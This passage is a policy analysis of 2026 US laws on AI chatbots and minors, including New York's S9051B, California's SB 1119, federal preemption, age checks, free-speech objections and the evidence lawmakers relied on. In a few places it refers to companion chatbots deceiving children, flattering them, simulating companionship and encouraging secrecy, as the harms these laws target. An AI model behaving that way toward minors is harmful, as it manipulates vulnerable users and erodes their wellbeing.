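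A federal law could also weaken protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. The House package left out such a provision, but 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger rules. If Congress replaced state laws with only a disclosure rule, teenagers in California and New York would lose most of the new defaults.

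### Who should have to act

Ambrose proposes an opt-in "child flag", which a parent could set when setting up a device or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users. Parents would need to act only once per device, and companies would not have to collect more personal information. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce inconsistent rules that are hard to comply with and protect children poorly.

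California has adopted a similar idea, but it will require operating systems to ask for an age when someone sets up an account. Ambrose's flag would exist only if someone added it, so a child whose parent didn't add it would look like an adult. Asking during setup would probably reach more families than Snapchat's or Discord's parental tools did, because parents would not have to find the setting themselves. But it would still miss parents who never set up their child's device.

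Some supporters of parental control want the law to require it. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that the voluntary approach has failed, citing the case of a Texas boy who sued Character.AI. His parents did what advocates of opt-in protection ask and set Apple's controls to block apps rated above 12+, but he could still download Character.AI because the App Store had wrongly rated it 12+. More accurate ratings would have helped this family, but not families that never turned the controls on.

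Common Sense Media helped develop New York's law. The organisation's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), focuses on features that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the organisation's chief executive, James Steyer, calling the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". The law could protect children whose parents know nothing about chatbots, but it overrides parents who would choose milder restrictions for a mature 17-year-old.

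Business groups object more to the wording than to the aim. The Business Council argued in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the definitions in an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, also opposed the bill. Lawmakers later amended it, but some terms remain vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a tutor that tells a pupil "great question" might count as flattering them.

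The attorney general could answer much of this criticism with regulations that give examples. Until then, a cautious company might block minors rather than risk a penalty of $25,000 per violation, and those minors would lose a study aid.

OpenAI has publicly supported age-based defaults. Its Teen Safety Blueprint (November 2025) recommended using an under-18 version when a user's age is in doubt. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure with age assurance, parental controls and independent audits. Such rules would cost OpenAI less than they would cost competitors that had not yet built a teen mode, so its support is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were seeking wording in such laws that would exempt some of their key products.

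Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks both sides pay too little attention to the models themselves. Its report found that current and proposed safeguards rely mainly on age limits and parental controls (MacKenzie, *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*). The group wants federal agencies to develop national tests of chatbot safety for minors. In Mock and colleagues' tests, the choice of model could matter more than a protective prompt, which supports the group's criticism. California's required risk assessments partly address this criticism, but each company can choose its own tests.

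### Free speech objections

In the United States, the main constitutional objection is that these laws restrict speech. A government normally needs a very strong justification to restrict speech based on its content, and New York's law bars a chatbot from giving a minor its "personal opinions". Civil liberties groups have called the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A second objection is that age checks make adults give up some privacy before they can read or say something lawful.

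Supporters can reply that the laws regulate how a product behaves, especially when it deceives children. The judge in Megan Garcia's case rejected Character.AI's free speech argument, but other courts do not have to follow that early ruling.

No court appears to have ruled on SB 1119 or S9051B, but earlier Supreme Court decisions could support either side of a challenge. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors because the games were protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages, even though the law placed some burden on adults. The Texas case concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, so it supports bans on explicit roleplay more than bans on flattery or opinions.

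In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds stand. It considered the challenge to the law's age checks premature because they were not yet in force. The chatbot law, SB 1119, relies on the same age-check standard when a device signal is unavailable, which will often happen when people use a chatbot in a web browser. A later ruling against that standard could weaken SB 1119 too.

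Rules on notifications and time would probably be easier to defend in court than limits on what a chatbot may tell minors, because they do not depend on what the chatbot says. Under both laws, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can stay in force.

### The evidence lawmakers used

Lawmakers relied largely on individual cases and on surveys of how many young people use chatbots. California named its law after Adam Raine. At the New York signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Newspaper coverage of the signing, including *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

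These cases and surveys are good reasons to investigate a risk, but they do not show which design reduces it. Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's bill, developed it with Common Sense Media and the attorney general's office. The bill used the most current research on AI companions, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Such research can support a ban on a particular behaviour, such as encouraging secrecy. California's limits of one hour per session and two hours per day are harder to justify, since no controlled trial appears to have tested them on chatbot users.

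The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) acknowledged that these products can comfort users as well as harm them. But the final law requires companies to assess a chatbot's harms and does not require them to assess the help that minors would lose under the restrictions. A company could comply without checking whether teenagers in distress had moved to a less careful service.

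There are no data yet on the effects of the new laws, because their main duties have not begun. For six months in 2027, New York's rules will be in force while most of California's are not, so researchers could compare teenagers in the two states. That comparison will fail if companies introduce one national version in January. California's audits will not provide data on outcomes either, since they examine whether a company follows the law, and the first are not due until 2029.
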